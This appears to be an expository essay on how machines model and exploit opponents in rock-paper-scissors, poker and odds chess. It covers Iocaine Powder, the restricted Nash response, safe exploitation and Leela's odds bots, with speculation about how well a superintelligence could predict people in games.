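The language models in this study played bots, not people. A bot that follows one rule in 90% of 300 rounds is far more regular than a person, who may get bored or suspicious. The comparison shows that these models find fixed rules faster than people do, but it doesn't measure how much the models would win against people.

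A more capable language model also does not always do better against an opponent that is itself learning. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) reports on a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places, which is equivalent to matching pennies. The opponents were again programs, some of which modeled how the other player learns. Playing as the seeker against the most sophisticated opponent in the main tests, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost an average of 4.9 points per 50-round match, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-OSS-20B, playing as the hider, chose correctly 48.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high.

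Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on recorded games. When they told it what the opponent currently believed about GPT-5.4's next move, its choices matched the best reply 96% of the time, up from 67%, though this test covered only 54 decisions. When it had to infer those beliefs from the moves, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Like the agent that Cross and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 was much better at using a description of its opponent than at producing one. A superintelligence would presumably produce better descriptions, but these experiments do not show how much better they could be when based on only a few hundred moves.

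### Outguessing

So far the predictor has used patterns to predict the opponent's next move and played the move that beats it. An opponent who expects this can play something else, the predictor can allow for that, and so on. Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder, which won the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition in 1999, handles this regress. Its name comes from a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds the poison.

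Suppose the program has a method that uses past moves to predict the opponent's next one, and the method predicts rock. The program could accept the prediction and play paper, or it could assume that the opponent expects paper and will play scissors, and so play rock.

| What the program assumes | Opponent's move | Program's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent follows the pattern | Rock | Paper |
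| The opponent expects paper | Scissors | Rock |
| The opponent expects rock | Paper | Scissors |

An opponent who expects scissors plays rock, and the reply to rock is paper, so one more step of reasoning leads back to the start. However many times the players second-guess each other, a single prediction can lead to only three replies.

The opponent may be using the same method to predict Iocaine Powder, so the program also applies the method to its own past moves. Suppose the method predicts that the program will play rock. An opponent who trusts that prediction will play paper, so the program should play scissors. If the opponent expects scissors and plays rock, the program should play paper, and if the opponent expects paper and plays scissors, the program should play rock. These three replies are in addition to the original three.

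With six candidate replies and only three moves, there is usually an argument for every move, and thinking harder about the regress does not settle which argument is right. Iocaine Powder works out how each of the six would have done in earlier rounds and follows the one with the best record. This treats the opponent's level of second-guessing as one more habit to detect. Once the program has identified that level, a person who always thinks exactly one step ahead is as easy to beat as someone who never thinks ahead.

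A superintelligence might recognize a person's level of reasoning sooner, or notice what makes them change it. It would gain nothing by reasoning more than one step further than the person does, since the best reply to someone who thinks two steps ahead is to think three steps ahead.

Any pattern-finder that follows a known rule is vulnerable in the same way. Take a program that counts how often its opponent has played each move, expects the most common one, and breaks ties at random. An opponent who keeps the same counts can beat it in cycles of three rounds:

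1. The counts are level, so the program's move is random. The opponent plays rock and breaks even on average.
2. Rock is now ahead, so the program plays paper. The opponent plays scissors and wins.
3. Rock and scissors are level, so the program plays either paper or rock. The opponent plays paper, which ties with paper and beats rock.

The counts are then level again. The opponent wins an average of 0.5 per round for as long as the game lasts, while playing each move exactly a third of the time. If the program used a fixed rule to break ties, the opponent could win every round.

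Language models that look for patterns in an opponent's play can become predictable themselves. Wang and colleagues' program for predicting Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual next move a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random play. The model needs much of this regularity to exploit a predictable bot, but an opponent who knew about it could use it against the model. A machine can limit this risk by mixing in random moves, or by returning to random play when its predictions start to fail, though it will then win less (the section on poker covers safer ways to exploit an opponent).

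### Why two good predictors cannot both succeed

Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Each wants to win and knows for certain what the other will show. If both are about to show heads, Ben should switch to tails. If Ann is about to show heads and Ben tails, Ann should switch. In the other two combinations, one player should also switch, so at least one player must be wrong about the other or must fail to act on a correct prediction. Their predictions can both be right only if they are about probabilities, with each player expecting the other to choose at random and each doing so, but then neither gains an advantage by predicting the other.

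Learning over many rounds does not remove the difficulty. John Nachbar studied this problem in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other's choices are independent draws with some fixed but unknown bias towards heads. Each counts the other's choices, estimates the bias, and plays the best reply to it. Both are then following a counting rule, which the other ruled out by assuming a fixed bias.

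The players could widen their beliefs to include counting rules, but the best reply to a counting rule is a strategy that outguesses it, and that strategy may lie outside the wider set. Nachbar proved that this problem has no general solution for a large class of repeated games. If both players consider a sufficiently varied set of strategies and can learn to predict the strategies in it, the set cannot contain their own best replies.

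Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a stronger conclusion in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001). In their version, each player is perfectly rational but does not know exactly how much each outcome is worth to the other. Because of these small differences in payoffs, a rational player almost always finds one side of the coin strictly better and has no reason to randomize. The other player learns from the moves and adjusts, which changes what the first player should do next. Foster and Young showed that in some games, whatever learning method the players use, at least one player's predicted probabilities are far from the true ones for a lasting share of the rounds.

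These theorems apply only when both players choose the best reply to what they predict. They do not rule out a machine accurately predicting a human who predicts the machine badly, or who predicts it well but does not choose the best reply.

Ismail's proof, mentioned earlier, gives the human much better odds because it assumes that the human can read the machine's code, always plays the best reply and stays unpredictable to the machine. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, he calls the last assumption Freedom of the Mind. He counts a machine as superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one two-player game, never does worse than the human in any, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average.

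His proof that no such machine can exist uses the centipede game. Two players take turns to continue or stop. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops gets the larger share. If both players reason backwards from the last turn, each should stop before the other does, so the first player should stop at once. In experiments with long versions of the game, people rarely stop at once, and they earn more as a result. A machine that nearly always did so would therefore be below average. But if it continues often enough to avoid that, the human can read its code to see when it plans to stop, then stop just before it does and take the larger share.

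The argument does not apply to rock-paper-scissors. A human who read the code of a machine that plays at random would learn only that each move has a one-third chance, which would not help them beat it. The centipede game suits the proof because it is not zero-sum and its equilibrium strategy earns less than ordinary human play.

Real people also violate all three of Ismail's assumptions. They do not reliably find the best reply; Brockbank and Vul's students missed the harder rules. A person with access to the code would still have to work out what it was about to do, which Aaronson could not do when he played matching pennies against a simple program he had written himself. Freedom of the Mind also fails, because the 27-count bots predicted people well enough to beat them without any access to their brains. Ismail accepts that if any one of the three assumptions fails, his theorem no longer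 rules out a superhuman machine.

The limits on mutual prediction would matter more against a person who could keep up with the machine's reasoning. For most people, how far the machine could exploit them depends in practice on how regular their play is and how quickly they notice they are losing.

### The robot hand that always wins

One machine beats people at rock-paper-scissors in every round. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand with a high-speed camera that recognizes the shape of the person's hand within about a millisecond, while the person is still forming it. The robot then makes the winning shape so quickly that the two seem to move together. It keeps no record of the person's habits and would do just as well against someone who chose every move by rolling a die. In effect, the robot moves second, which is against the rules of a closed game.

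## Poker: exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

Poker players who adapt to an opponent risk being exploited in return, as do rock-paper-scissors players who look for patterns. They also have to learn about opponents whose cards they often don't see. Researchers have worked on these problems since the 1990s. Poker now has the best-developed methods for profiting from a model of an opponent without relying on it too much, although the programs that beat the best human players used none of them.

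### Winning without a model

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. In 2019 their six-player program, Pluribus, won about 0.048 big blinds a hand over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, after a correction for some of the luck of the cards.

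Both programs approximated equilibrium play. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) points out that programs of this kind base their decisions on the cards and bets in the current hand and ignore everything the opponent did in earlier hands. Libratus used the professionals' habits only to repair its own weaknesses, not to exploit theirs. Overnight, it worked out better replies to bet sizes that they often chose and that its original strategy covered only roughly.

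*DeepStack* (2017) describes another strong program of that period, designed mainly to minimize exploitability. Earlier competition programs were also designed to play an equilibrium strategy, but they calculated it for a simplified version of the game. A fairly simple attacker with access to their action probabilities could win four times as much from them as from a player who folds every hand. The same attacker lost over 0.35 big blinds a hand to DeepStack, though a more sophisticated one might have found a weakness.

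With two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game. With six it guarantees nothing, and Pluribus relied on the strategy working well in practice. A match against professionals is also a contest to finish ahead, so a program that is already winning has little reason to risk its lead for a bigger one. When total winnings decide the result, a program has more reason to seek bigger wins. In two successive years, the winner of such an event at the main computer poker competition lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first (Johanson and Bowling, 2009, *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*).

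The professionals who played Libratus were also looking for weaknesses in its play, and they compared notes in the evenings. If Libratus had departed from equilibrium to exploit them, they would have had more weaknesses to find.

### One hand

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and one player, the bettor, may bet 1 more. Half the time the bettor holds a hand that is sure to win, and otherwise one that is sure to lose. The other player, the caller, does not know which. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the stronger hand wins all 3 chips. If the bettor does not bet, the stronger hand wins the pot.

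The bettor should always bet the winning hand. It earns 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls. A bluff, meaning a bet with the losing hand, earns 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls. If the bettor bluffs with a fraction b of the losing hands and the caller calls with probability c, the bettor's average winnings are

0.5(1 + c) + 0.5b(1 − 2c).

In equilibrium the caller calls half the time, which makes bluffing and giving up equally good for the bettor. The bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands, which makes calling and folding equally good for the caller. The bettor then earns 0.75 on average.

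| Bettor's play with a losing hand | Caller calls 40% | Caller calls 50% | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A caller who calls only 40% of the time folds too much. The equilibrium bettor does not profit from this mistake, and a bettor who always bluffs earns 0.05 more. But if the caller switches to always calling, the bluffer earns only 0.50, which is 0.25 less than equilibrium play. Let q be the chance that the caller has switched. Always bluffing pays only if

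0.05(1 − q) > 0.25q,

which means that q must be below one in six. Someone who is 80% sure that the caller still folds too much, and thinks the alternative is a caller who always calls, should stick to equilibrium play.

Bluffing with only slightly more than half of the losing hands still risks five units for each unit of gain. A bettor who bluffs with 60% of them gains 0.01 against the 40% caller and risks 0.05 against someone who always calls. The ratio is the same in matching pennies against someone who shows heads 60% of the time. Always guessing heads wins 0.20 a round on average, but loses 1 a round if the person switches to always showing tails.

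A more predictable opponent offers a better trade-off between gain and risk, but the risk remains. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves this for matching pennies when the prediction is that the opponent will always show the same side. A player who ignores the prediction and chooses at random earns 1 less than the best reply would have, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A player who trusts it completely earns as much as the best reply if it is right and 2 less if it is wrong. Any strategy that halves the shortfall when the prediction is right, from 1 to 0.5, raises the possible shortfall when it is wrong from 1 to at least 1.5.

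### Best responses to the wrong opponent

Real models of an opponent are always somewhat wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much such errors hurt the player relying on the model in two-player limit hold'em, where the bet sizes are fixed. They typically watched each of seven poker programs play 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each situation, and calculated a best response to those frequencies. The full game has about 10^18 states, so they grouped similar hands to reduce the number to 6.45 billion.

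Each best response played against the program it was built to exploit, the other six programs, and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives some of the results in big blinds per hand.

| Strategy | Against its intended opponent | Against the other seven | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2.170 | −0.701 to −0.305 | −0.142 |
| Best response to A80 | 1.048 | −0.557 to −0.231 | −0.148 |
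| Best response to PsOpti4 | 0.137 | −0.231 to −0.085 | −0.129 |
| Best response to S1239 | 0.106 | −0.089 to 0.105 | 0.003 |
| Near-equilibrium play | (none) | 0.017 to 0.123 | 0.056 |

A60 was a failed experiment and a terrible player. Against a best response based on the right model, it lost more than the 0.75 a hand it would have lost by always folding. Near-equilibrium play won only 0.093 a hand from it, about 4% of what that best response won. Using the wrong model was even worse, as all six best responses to other programs lost to A60.

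Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were nearly the same player, produced by the same method from the same simplified game and differing only in how long the calculation had run. Near-equilibrium play beat S1239 by 0.070, the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by 0.075, and the best response to S1239 itself beat it by 0.106. Against S1239, then, a model of S1399 added 0.005 to the margin from near-equilibrium play, while the correct model added 0.036. Against S1399, a model of S1239 added 0.023 and the correct model added 0.050. Even with opponents this similar, using a model of one against the other gave between a seventh and a half of the gain from the correct model.

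A population model might capture much more of the gain available against weak human players, because they tend to share large mistakes, such as calling too often. Those two programs both played close to equilibrium, so their remaining mistakes were small and could easily differ from each other.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues wanted a strategy that would exploit the model without losing so heavily when it was wrong. Their solution, the restricted Nash response, comes from a modified game. Before each hand of this game, a random draw decides whether the opponent must play exactly as the model predicts, with probability p, or can play however they like, with probability 1 − p. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) states that only the opponent sees the result. The machine calculates its equilibrium strategy for the modified game and uses it in the real one.

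When p is 0, the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, the free opponent does whatever hurts the machine most, so the machine ends up maximizing

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (payoff against the worst possible opponent).

The machine can always play the equilibrium instead, so it accepts a risk only if p times the gain is at least (1 − p) times the risk. Its exploitability is therefore never more than p/(1 − p) times what it gains against the model. In the single hand above, where each unit of gain brings five units of risk, the machine plays the equilibrium when p is below 5/6 and always bluffs when p is above 5/6.

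Hold'em contains a huge number of decisions, and some offer far better trades than five to one. As p rises from 0, the machine makes the best trades first. The full best responses that Johanson and colleagues tested were exploitable for several big blinds a hand, many times more than a player loses by always folding. They found that stopping a little short of a full best response gave up only a small part of the winnings and removed most of the exploitability. They also proved that, if the model of the opponent is right, no strategy with the same exploitability earns more than a restricted Nash response. Choosing at random before each hand between best response and equilibrium play gives a worse trade.

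*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tests a version that looks only a limited number of moves ahead, using Leduc hold'em, the six-card game described earlier. At p = 0.5, the program's exploitability can in theory be at most equal to its gain, but in the tests it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The program could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. Against opponents who were close to optimal, however, it sometimes became exploitable for more than it gained.

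The value of p reflects how much the machine trusts the model, and the method does not specify it. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* gives 0.95 and 0.99 as typical choices, which in principle allow an exploitability of 19 or 99 times the gain. The paper nevertheless considers the method too cautious for someone fairly confident in the model, because it assumes that an opponent who departs from the model plays the most damaging strategy possible. A slight error in the model does little harm. In the single hand, always bluffing still earns 0.775 if the opponent calls 45% of the time when the model predicts 40%. The danger comes from opponents who play very differently from the model or who change how they play.

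### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm developed a stricter method, safe exploitation, which guarantees at least the value of the game on average over the whole match. The machine starts with equilibrium play and keeps a running total, initially zero, of what the opponent has given away. The total grows when the opponent makes a gift, meaning a mistake that loses value even against equilibrium play. The machine may then use a strategy that is exploitable for up to the current total. It adds any winnings from that strategy to the total, and risks only what the opponent has already given it. The total is based on average payoffs so that lucky cards don't count as gifts.

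If the machine is the caller in the hand above, a human who holds the winning hand and doesn't bet collects the pot of 1, instead of the average of 1.5 that a bet would have earned. The machine can add the difference of 0.5 to its account. If it also predicts that this human will bluff too often, it can now call every bet. That risks 0.25 a hand if the human has stopped bluffing, so the 0.5 covers two hands.

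The machine can never use the method as the bettor in this game. Every calling frequency does equally well against the equilibrium bettor, so a caller who folds too much makes no gifts and the account stays at zero. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors, where exploiting even a person who always plays rock requires taking a real risk.

Safe exploitation therefore suits opponents who make outright blunders. Equilibrium play won about 9 big blinds per 100 hands from A60, so a safe exploiter would quickly have built up useful winnings to risk. It would have had almost nothing to risk against the scripted opponents that Caen and colleagues built, because they lost practically nothing to equilibrium play.

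The method also assumes that the machine knows an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts against the worst result the machine could get with its approximate strategy, instead of against the value of the game. This lets programs with imperfect strategies exploit opponents, but with a weaker guarantee.

### How many hands a model needs

As in matching pennies, a 60/40 habit takes about 92 observations to detect reliably. In the single hand above, an equilibrium bettor bets three times out of four, so detecting a caller who calls only 40% of the time takes about 120 hands. Hold'em players hardly ever face the same situation that often, so separate counts for each situation grow very slowly.

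Johanson and Bowling tested this with Orange, a slightly over-aggressive program that was exploitable for 0.028 big blinds a hand in their simplified game. They built models of Orange from between 100 and 1 million observed hands and calculated restricted Nash responses. With fewer than 100,000 hands, trusting the model more (a higher p) made the response more exploitable and reduced its winnings from Orange. Even with a million hands, a response with a high p did worse against Orange itself than against the model, because it was exploiting errors in the model.

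Each of Libratus's opponents played about 1,500 hands a day. At that rate, one person would need over two months to play 100,000 hands, nearly two years to play a million, and about nine years to play the 5 million that Johanson and colleagues typically used. They also assumed that the observer sees both players' cards in every hand.

The quality of a model also depended on the opponent in the observed hands. Most of the models came from games against a program that never folded and called or raised at random, which forced the other player into many different situations. When Johanson and Bowling watched a million hands of Orange playing itself, the resulting model was useless because it contained no observations of situations that Orange avoided, and the counter-strategy led straight into them. Records of a person's ordinary games would have the same gaps, and playing strangely against the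 person to fill them could lose a lot of money.

Johanson and Bowling's method, the data biased response, adjusts how much the machine relies on its predictions of the opponent in each situation, based on how much evidence it has there. The machine exploits habits it has seen often and guards against the opponent's strongest play elsewhere. Johanson and Bowling report that the method performs well even with very limited data.

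Folded hands are another obstacle, because neither side normally shows its cards when a player folds. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, explains why this prevents the machine from simply counting how often an opponent bluffs. If the opponent bets and the machine folds, the machine does not know whether to count the bet as a bluff or as a bet with a strong hand. It could call to find out, but it would lose more chips whenever the hand was strong. The hands it does see are also a biased sample, because they are the ones in which nobody folded. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) defines a measure of how much of this hidden behaviour a player can uncover without its average payoff falling below a chosen minimum.

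Programs need this much data largely because they treat every situation separately. Someone who folds too often to one large bet will probably do so to another, and a program built on this assumption can learn from far fewer hands. Caen and colleagues' program tracks just fifteen running frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds when facing a raise. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program started with a model of the opponent playing roughly an equilibrium strategy and adjusted it as evidence came in, which was enough to exploit weak programs at limit hold'em. A superintelligence would presumably generalize much better and could start from everything known about how people play, but nobody has measured how few hands it would need.

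Even a player with a perfect model of the opponent needs many hands to profit reliably. The result of a hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 6 big blinds, so a player who wins an average of 0.1 big blinds a hand needs about 14,000 hands for a 97.5% chance of being ahead. At the pace of the Libratus match, that would take more than nine days.

### False patterns

A human who knows that the machine is modelling them can give it misleading data. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* gives the example of a player who starts very cautiously, waits for the opponent to begin exploiting this, and then becomes aggressive. This can also happen without planning, because someone who gets poor cards for an hour will look cautious, may realise this, and can start bluffing.

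In the hand described above, the human can set a trap at little cost. Calling 40% of the time loses nothing against an equilibrium bettor, so the human can keep doing it until the machine responds by always bluffing. The machine then bets in every hand instead of three out of four. An equilibrium bettor would bet ten times in a row only about 6% of the time, so after ten straight bets the human can be fairly confident that the machine has changed its strategy. Those ten hands cost the human an average of 0.5 chips in total. The human then calls every bet and gains an average of 0.25 chips a hand. The machine should soon detect this, since a 40% caller would call five times in a row only about 1% of the time, but by then the human has won back an average of 1.25 chips.

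The trap fails against safe exploitation because the machine risks only what it has gained, on average, from the human's mistakes. To tempt it into taking a risk, the human would have to make plays that lose money on average, and could expect to win back no more than those plays lost. A restricted Nash response allows the machine some expected loss but limits its size.

To win more than these methods allow, a machine has to estimate how likely the human is to switch. In the single hand, it has to determine whether that chance is above or below one in six. Knowing the person could help more here than in estimating how often they call, because a few hundred hands will show their calling frequency but little about whether they set traps or how they react when they notice someone bluffing them. Their old games against other opponents might show this.

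### Programs since 2025

Recent programs learn to exploit opponents during play, but their published tests use scripted or randomly generated opponents in very small games. Ganzfried used Kuhn poker, which has three cards and at most one bet. He first showed that a leading earlier method can fail even against an opponent who never changes strategy. That method draws a few possible strategies in advance and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the three candidate strategies play them with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The average of the three matches the opponent's strategy exactly. As evidence accumulates, however, the method puts all its weight on the first candidate, which is wrong but fits slightly better than the other two.

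His replacement searches the full range of strategies for the one that best fits the observed hands and the starting assumptions, and allows for cards it did not see. If the opponent's strategy never changes and the machine keeps reaching every situation, the model approaches that strategy. He tested it against 100 randomly generated opponents over 3,000 hands each, with an initial stake of $1 per player. By the end it was winning $0.573 a hand. A full best response would have won $0.576, and the equilibrium strategy that does best against each opponent would have won $0.173.

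Most of that gain did not depend on knowing the individual opponent. The random opponents chose each action with equal probability on average, and Ganzfried's program started with this information. A machine with only this information would bet every hand. Against an average opponent, it would win $1.50 with a king and $0.50 with a queen, and lose $0.50 with a jack, for an average win of $0.50 a hand. That is roughly $0.33 more than equilibrium play would earn. Even a perfect model of each individual would earn only $0.40 more than equilibrium play, so it would add about $0.08.

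AlphaExploitem, a program by Murgoci and colleagues, reads the full record of earlier hands against its current opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand against eight scripted opponents it had met in training. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, it won 0.54. Without the record, it could use only its general skill and what it had learned about such opponents in training, so roughly half of its winnings came from observing the opponent it was playing. Against twelve scripted opponents it had not met in training, it won 1.16 big blinds a hand with the record and 0.52 without it.

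These scripted opponents were much cruder than most people. One raised 95% of the time whatever its cards, another folded 95% of the time, and a third always called. Almost none changed style during play, though one in the Kuhn poker tests switched between wild aggression and constant folding every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not properly test the program against opponents who adapt.

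Caen and colleagues used subtler scripted opponents and made smaller gains. They suspect that their program did worst against the mild over-caller because it tried to bluff an opponent that rarely folds. A program can predict calls correctly and still choose a bad reply. The team lists tests against people as future work.

Both teams checked that their programs were still safe by playing them against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc, and Caen and colleagues' program did 0.050 big blinds a hand worse than equilibrium play would have. This is a weak test, because an equilibrium opponent does not adapt to exploit weaknesses. The bettor who always bluffs would pass it, earning the full 0.75 against an equilibrium caller, but would lose 0.25 a hand to anyone who always calls.

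General-purpose language models have also become competent at small betting games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 new two-player games with hidden cards, so that models could not rely on remembered solutions, and calculated exact equilibria for 27 of them. In those 27 games, the five leading models tested broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. Murgoci and colleagues still say language models struggle to match dedicated poker programs, so these results may not carry over to full-size hold'em.

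Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know the opponent. They had language models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against those strategies, sometimes with a full description of the opponent and sometimes without. The description added an average of 0.72 chips a game, with a wide margin of error (0.19 to 1.30). In five games they could also calculate the worst and best possible replies, and they scored the models on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 with the description, and 0.81 and 0.71 without it. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, scored 0.53 either way.

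The stronger models could therefore exploit an opponent almost perfectly when given a correct description of that opponent. They had no chance to work out a description themselves, because each match was a single deal and they remembered nothing from earlier matches. No humans played in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how much a model of one real person would help at poker.

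## Chess at material odds: a model of human error against pure strength

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Players have long used odds to make uneven games worth playing, and in recent years the strongest chess programs have given odds to humans. Against correct play, a side missing a knight, a rook or a queen almost certainly loses, so the game is worth −1 to the machine, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Anything the machine scores above that comes from the human's mistakes. Programs that are all far stronger than any human have had very different results at the same handicap, largely because they are built on different assumptions about their opponent.

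### Stockfish without a queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. Chess ratings are based on results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. titotal puts his rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. From the normal starting position, the rating formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game.

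| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Knight | Lost every game |

He kept his pieces protected and traded them whenever he could. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), he started the queen-odds games with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights would make the count 27 to 18, raising his lead from 30% to 50%. With fewer pieces left, Stockfish also had fewer ways to trap his. He lost only the game in which he blundered his queen.

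Rook odds were far harder, although a rook counts for only one point less than two bishops. A rook usually stays in its corner through the opening, so Stockfish played that phase with practically equal forces. By the time titotal could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has watched many odds games, values the pieces differently at the start. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he counts the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. On that scale two bishops are worth nearly as much as a queen, which makes titotal's results much less surprising.

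A handicap is also worth less to a weaker player. In an older comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. When titotal was a child, his father could beat him at queen odds. Stockfish is a far better player than his father, but it could not beat titotal at those odds now.

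titotal wrote his essay against the idea that nobody can expect to beat a more intelligent opponent. He concludes that some disadvantage is always too large for intelligence to overcome. The game with only a king and pawns, described at the start, is already a convincing example. His games are weaker evidence that a queen is too large a handicap against a player like him, because Stockfish was not trying to beat a player like him.

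### When every move loses

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. In a lost position every move loses to those replies, so game theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. The value of the game is −1, which is also the worst possible result, so every strategy guarantees that value, even resigning at once, and counts as an equilibrium strategy. Stockfish still has to move, and in effect it picks the move that leaves it least far behind if the human replies well, which a player rated 1100 usually won't do.

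Suppose the machine can either play a safe move, which scores 20% on average, or set a trap, which scores 10% if the human finds the one correct reply and 70% otherwise. A program that assumes the best reply compares 10% with 20% and plays safe. But if the human finds the correct reply half the time, the trap scores 40% on average, twice as much as the safe move. The trap is better if the human finds the reply less than five times in six.

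A machine in a theoretically lost position can play for mistakes without giving up any guarantee, unlike a poker program that departs from equilibrium play. This remains true at least until those mistakes give the machine a position it could hold against good play.

titotal saw the point himself. After his fifty games at rook odds, he remarked that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish in the same position, by choosing traps that he in particular would find difficult.

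### Programs that expect mistakes

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free chess program built by volunteers. Its neural network learned mainly from games the program played against itself. Since late 2023, some volunteers have adapted it for odds games on Lichess, a free chess website, with a separate bot for each of the main handicaps. Kaufman runs most of the bots on his home computers. By December 2025 they had played more than a million games.

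At first the volunteers changed only a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as though its opponent were weaker. It then scores complicated positions higher than simple ones, because a stronger player gains more from complications. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt of 450, which represents a rating advantage of about 450 points. With contempt alone, the queen-odds bot performed like a player rated about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games, which usually give each player ten minutes or more.

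titotal's rapid rating on Lichess was 1600, so even this early bot would have been expected to take about three quarters of the points from him at queen odds. Stockfish took one tenth. The comparison is rough, because he played only ten games and mentions no time limit for his own moves, but the gap is wide. Both programs were far stronger than he needed them to be at ordinary chess.

Explaining how contempt changes play, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves in odds chess matters much less than creating and keeping tension. The program often has to accept an even worse position to get any winning chances, for instance by giving up a pawn or two on top of the missing piece.

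In 2024 the volunteers retrained the network itself. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes how they had Leela play knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human players, then trained the network on the results. Kaufman reports that 100,000 to 500,000 games were enough for each new network because training started from one that already played well. The imitators included the Maia networks, which learned to predict the moves of players of a given rating. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, explains in the same discussion that Leela always played the handicapped side and the imitator always had all its pieces. The new network therefore learned how to play when a piece down, and it also learned a population model of which replies people are likely to choose.

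The retrained network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The previous best record against grandmasters at that handicap and speed belonged to Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Counting draws as half a point, the network scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%. The opponents differed, but that is a large gap between two programs that no human can beat at ordinary chess.

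### Search-contempt

A network's initial assessment of a position isn't enough to play well, so Leela also searches ahead. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that the usual search method undermined what the network had learned about people, and changed the search method.

The usual search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position on each visit. A visit starts from the current position and follows a line of moves. At each position along the way, the program takes the move with the highest value of

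Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result on earlier visits, for the player to move. P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours plausible moves that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. When a visit reaches a new position, the network estimates the result there and the program updates the averages along the line of moves that led to it.

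This rule applies to both players. At first the search tries the replies that the network predicts a human would play. As it evaluates them, it visits the better ones more often, and eventually nearly all visits go to the strongest reply, however hard that reply would be for a person to see.

Joshi's version works as follows.

1. Where it is the machine's turn, the search uses the ordinary rule throughout.
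2. Where it is the opponent's turn, it uses the ordinary rule until the position has had a fixed number of visits.
3. It then records how those visits were divided among the opponent's possible replies, and freezes the proportions.
4. On every later visit it picks the opponent's reply at random in the frozen proportions, even if one of the replies has turned out to be far stronger than the rest.

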